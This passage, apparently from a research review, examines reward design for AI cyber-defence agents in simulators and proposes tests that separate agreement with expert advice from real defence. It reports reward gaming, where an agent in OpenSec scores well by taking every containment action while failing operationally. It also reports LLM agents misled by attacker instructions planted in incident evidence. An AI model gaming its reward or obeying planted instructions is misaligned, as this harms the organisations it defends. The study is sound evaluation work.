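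In MiniCAGE, the positive reward also requires the attacker to be in the user subnet, the negative reward applies when an Impact action succeeds, and the complex reward is the standard CAGE 2 formula.

The gap was widest on large networks. With 50 machines, decoys and the attacker moving first, all 50 agents trained on the two rewards for a clean network (25 on each) found the best possible policy. None of the 50 agents trained on dense rewards did, and they left an average of 10 to 13 machines compromised. When the turn order was random, all the agents did badly. Those trained on the best reward still left 18 of the 50 machines compromised, against 31 or 32 for those trained on dense rewards.

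Partial credit may explain this. With a penalty for each machine lost, losing ten instead of eleven counts as progress, so an agent can settle into a mediocre defence, much as Shang and colleagues found with language models. A reward given only for a completely clean network doesn't credit that improvement. Bates and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Fewer restorations without a penalty

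More surprisingly, agents can learn to use disruptive actions sparingly without being penalised for them. In MiniCAGE, agents trained on the sparse positive reward used Restore 66 times per episode, compared with 86 for agents trained on the standard reward, which penalises each use. About 63 of the 66 restorations were on user machines, whereas 57 of the standard agents' 86 were on enterprise hosts. Bates and colleagues suggest that the 1-point penalty discourages the standard agents from restoring user machines, so they wait until the attacker has reached a more important host.

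Agents rewarded for a clean network do not always restore machines sparingly. In Yawning Titan with the attacker moving first, agents trained on either reward for a clean network restored a machine on every step, while those with explicit penalties for actions did so on 81% of steps. When the defender moved first and had decoys, the sparse positive agents restored less than once per episode. Sparing use therefore seems to depend on whether the simulator offers a better way to keep the network clean. The ground-truth score does not distinguish these behaviours, because a defender that restores a machine on every step can still get the best possible score.

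### When sparse rewards fail

A sparse reward has to match the goal, and the agent has to receive it often enough to learn. The sparse negative reward fails because the agent receives it only when a disaster happens. As the agent gets better at defending, disasters become rarer and it has less to learn from.

A positive reward can also fail. In the 50-machine network without decoys, with the defender moving first, the attacker takes a machine at the end of 90% of steps, so even a perfect defender would earn the sparse positive reward on only about one step in ten. Agents trained with this reward left an average of 12.7 machines compromised, worse than the 8.3 and 8.8 under the two dense rewards. With the defender moving first and decoys available, DQN agents penalised for each compromised machine scored 0.77, better than the 1.25 and 2.12 under the two sparse rewards for a clean network.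 This contradicts Bates and colleagues' claim that a reward for a clean network produced the best DQN agents in every Yawning Titan configuration.

As the team acknowledges, network defence also suits sparse rewards unusually well, because each episode starts at or near the goal of a clean network. An agent that started with an already compromised network might never reach the first reward. The reward also depends on whether the network is clean, which the simulator can check but people in a real organisation may not know for certain.

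Adding the same constant to every reward leaves the best policy unchanged in episodes of fixed length, but the team found at first that it had a large effect on PPO. In their implementation, the policy and value networks shared a limit on the size of each update, and large errors in the value estimates took up most of that limit. After the team separated the two networks and adjusted some settings, the constant mattered much less. An advisor's bonus also raises the average reward, so some of its effect on learning could come from the higher average rather than the advice.

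### Measures that disagree

In MiniCAGE, which reward does best depends on the measure. The sparse positive agents have fewer compromised hosts on average, but in their worst 5% of episodes they have 3.11 compromised hosts per step, compared with 2.02 for the standard agents. They also suffer more Impacts. The ground-truth score counts a desktop and the operational server equally, so it too reflects a judgement about how much each host matters.

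On the standard CAGE reward, the sparse positive agents averaged −1.37 per step and the standard agents averaged −0.99. The standard agents' score is about −99 per episode, which supports the earlier suspicion that they were poorly trained. However, this wouldn't explain the results in Yawning Titan.

The published counts don't fit these averages either. Multiplying the reported Impacts, restorations and root access by the standard penalties gives roughly −73 per episode for the sparse positive agents and −116 for the standard ones, which reverses their order in the averages. The counts may come from a different selection of agents. Until someone resolves this, the evidence that sparse rewards produce better defence is fairly strong for the simple simulator and weak for CAGE 2.

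None of these agents had an advisor, but their evaluation method is also useful for agents trained with expert advice. It scores agents on more than one measure that was not used to train them.

### Rewards written by a language model

An advisor can also set the agent's rewards. In *Large Language Model-Based Reward Design for Deep Reinforcement Learning-Driven Autonomous Cyber Defense*, Mukherjee, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 to rewrite the reward values in the Cyberwheel simulator. The simulated network had 15 hosts, and the defender could place a decoy, remove one or do nothing.

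Human experts had set a 20-point penalty for placing a decoy. When the researchers asked for a more "proactive" defender, Claude changed this to a 20-point reward and added a penalty for doing nothing. After they refined the request, Claude proposed a 5-point penalty for a decoy. It also wrote "stealthy" and "aggressive" versions of the values for the attacker's actions.

The researchers then measured how long the attacker took to achieve its first Impact. This is a good choice, because a defender can't improve it merely by collecting the rewards that Claude wrote. The table gives the number of steps that the attacker needed in at least 95% of 50 test episodes, so higher is better:

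| Reward for placing a decoy | Original attacker values | Stealthy values | Aggressive values |
|---|---|---|---|
| −20 (experts) | 15 | 13 | 10 |
| +20 (Claude, first version) | 11 | 13 | 12 |
| −5 (Claude, second version) | 11 | 18 | 15 |

With the original attacker values, the agent rewarded for decoys did what the language model had encouraged and placed far more of them than the other two agents. But the attacker could reach its target sooner than under the experts' rewards, so the defence was worse by this measure. This is probably the closest published example of an agent following advice but defending a network less well, although it involves no ranked list.

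The evidence is thin, because each number depends on the two or three fastest attacks among 50, and the researchers report no repeated training runs. The attacker followed the same script in all nine combinations, and only the rewards changed. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest switching between defenders according to the type of attacker, but they never tested their agents against different types.

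### Scoring containment actions

An agent investigating alerts may write a convincing report and still shut down the wrong server. *OpenSec* (Barnes, 2026) describes a simulator that scores what the agent does. An LLM agent investigates logs, alerts and emails while an attacker moves from a phishing email towards stealing data. The agent can isolate a host, block a domain or reset a user's account, and the simulator checks each containment action against the true course of the attack.

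A correct containment action earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 0.5, up to a cap for each category. Each step costs 0.1. There are further points for identifying the attack correctly and a penalty of 2 for obeying instructions that the attacker has planted in the evidence. Failing to contain the attack carries no penalty. Barnes tested four models that were then among the strongest, with 40 incidents each. The last column is calculated from the two before it:

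| Model | Average reward | Incidents with any containment action | Incidents with a wrong action | Share with a wrong action, when the model acted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 3.45 | 92.5% | 65% | 70% |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.07 | 100% | 82.5% | 83% |
| Gemini 3 | 2.61 | 75% | 57.5% | 77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2.37 | 62.5% | 45% | 72% |

The model with the fewest wrong actions earned the lowest reward. Barnes warns that a model which tries every available action can score well while failing operationally, and the arithmetic shows why. If a containment action has probability p of being correct, its expected reward, including the step, is

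p − 0.5 × (1 − p) − 0.1

This is positive whenever p is above 0.4, so an action that is more likely wrong than right can still be worth taking. Once the agent reaches the cap, the only penalty for another mistake in that category is the 0.1 for the step.

Barnes describes Claude Sonnet 4.5 as partially calibrated because it waited longer to act and acted wrongly in fewer incidents. But all 40 incidents involved a real attack, and in 15 of them the model contained nothing. When it did act, it made a mistake about as often as DeepSeek 3.2. An agent that never acts would have the best false-alarm rate, so that rate needs to be reported with the share of attacks contained.

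The four models took between 46% and 63% of their containment actions without first retrieving trustworthy evidence about the target. Barnes also trained a small open model, Qwen3-4B, on the full reward. The trained model took a wrong action in 70% of incidents and a correct one in 47.5%, and it submitted a report in only 25%. Barnes gives no figures for the same model before training, so it's unclear whether the reward helped.

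### Tests that researchers have and have not run

Several tests could separate defence from agreement more directly. For most of them, there is no known example with a security agent that learned from an expert's advice:

| Test | With advised security agents | Nearest other evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Compare outcomes where agent and list disagree | None known | None known |
| Train on a reversed or random list | Zloof and colleagues, in alert triage | – |
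| Train on a subtly wrong list | None known | Centa and Preux, in grid worlds |
| Withdraw the bonus and continue training | Tholl and colleagues, but with no version that kept it | Forbes and colleagues, in a video game |
| Change the attacker after training | None known | – |
| Count interruptions and false alarms | Zloof and colleagues, false alarms only | Bates and colleagues; Barnes |
| Plot agreement against outcome over training | None known | Tiapkin and colleagues, with language models |

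#### Where the agent and the list disagree

A simulator makes it fairly easy to compare the agent's choices with the list's. When the agent is about to depart from the list, the researcher pauses the episode and makes two copies of the network's state. One copy continues with the agent's action and the other with the list's top action, and the same policy plays out the rest of both. If the agent's choices lead to fewer lost servers on average, the agent has learned something that the list doesn't contain. If the outcomes are the same, the disagreement is harmless.

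A single pair of copies is weak evidence, so the average has to cover many pairs. If the alert was false, for example, restoring the machine will look like a mistake even when it was the right response to that alert. If the remaining rewards vary about as much as the full-episode scores against Meander in the 2023 shaping study, 100 independent pairs would give a standard error of about 0.6 points, and 1,000 pairs about 0.2.

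This version can't detect bad advice that the agent has already adopted, because the agent then agrees with the list. To detect it, a researcher would also need an agent trained without the bonus, and would compare the two in states where the advised agent follows the list and the other would act differently. If the other agent's action turns out better, the advice has probably done harm.

#### Wrong lists and withdrawn bonuses

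Reversing the whole list is a crude test, since experts are seldom wrong about everything. A more realistic test would change only one recommendation, for example by ranking Remove above Restore when the attacker has root access on the operational server. The researcher would then check what the trained agent does in that situation. An agent that restores the server has learned from the environment despite the list, while one that keeps trying Remove has only learned to agree with the list.

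A fair comparison also needs an agent that gets a bonus of the same average size whatever it does, because a constant bonus can strongly affect PPO. Martinez and colleagues report neither control. Realistic errors could come from planted instructions like those in Barnes's simulator, which misled the four models in 15% to 25% of cases when they fitted the context of the incident. An LLM that draws up a list from the same logs might therefore pass the attacker's suggestions on to the agent.

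The best way to test the effect of removing the bonus is to copy a partly trained agent and continue training both copies, one with the bonus and one without. If the copy without the bonus improves more, the bonus was limiting the agent. If that copy gets worse, the agent still depended on the bonus. The 2023 shaping study proposed gradually returning to the original rewards, but left this for future work.

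#### Other attackers and the price of defence

Martinez and colleagues trained separate agents for the B-line and Meander attackers and gave the LLM different guidance for each. Testing each agent against the other attacker would show how much of its skill depends on that guidance. The drop in score should be compared with plain PPO's, because PPO would also do worse against an unfamiliar attacker. Bates and colleagues varied the turn order, but they tested each agent with the same order it was trained on.

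Every such test should report disruption separately from security, and security itself may need several measures. *Towards Hierarchical Cyber Defense with Large Language Models* (Doppalapudi, Bastian and Shah, 2026) tests LLMs that defend networks in Cyberwheel without any training for the task. One level of the defence picks a subnet and the other picks an action within it. On the smallest network, using Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, to pick only the subnets raised successful moves to new hosts from 5.3% of steps to 7.2%, compared with a defence trained entirely by PPO. Impacts rose from 1.2% to 16.5%, so tracking only the spread of the attack would have missed most of the damage.

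When the same model controlled both levels, Impacts fell to 0.1% or less on networks of 15, 100 and 1,010 hosts. All the tests used one random seed and 20 episodes per configuration. But the defender could also disconnect hosts, and the researchers do not report how often it disconnected healthy ones. Their reward includes a 10-point penalty for doing so, but the published results leave out the penalty. The equivalent figure in CAGE 2 would be the number of restorations on clean machines, but Bates and colleagues' totals don't separate these from useful restorations.

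#### Agreement and outcome over training

Agreement and defence may diverge only late in training, so a single test at the end can miss when this began. A researcher could measure both at regular checkpoints, using a fixed set of network states for agreement and fresh episodes for outcomes. The states have to stay fixed because an agent can otherwise raise its agreement by ending up more often in situations where agreeing is easy. The set should also include enough rare, serious situations to report agreement on them separately. Martinez and colleagues already score their agents at several checkpoints, so adding agreement would take little extra work.

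The same plot should include the advisor's own score as a defender. Doppalapudi and colleagues show that measuring this score is practical, and that an advisor's skill can depend heavily on the setting. When a 70-billion-parameter model specialised in cybersecurity defended the 15-host network, Impacts occurred in 0.05% of steps, compared with 11.6% on the largest network. If agreement keeps rising after the agent has overtaken the advisor, it is worth checking whether the agent is unlearning something useful.
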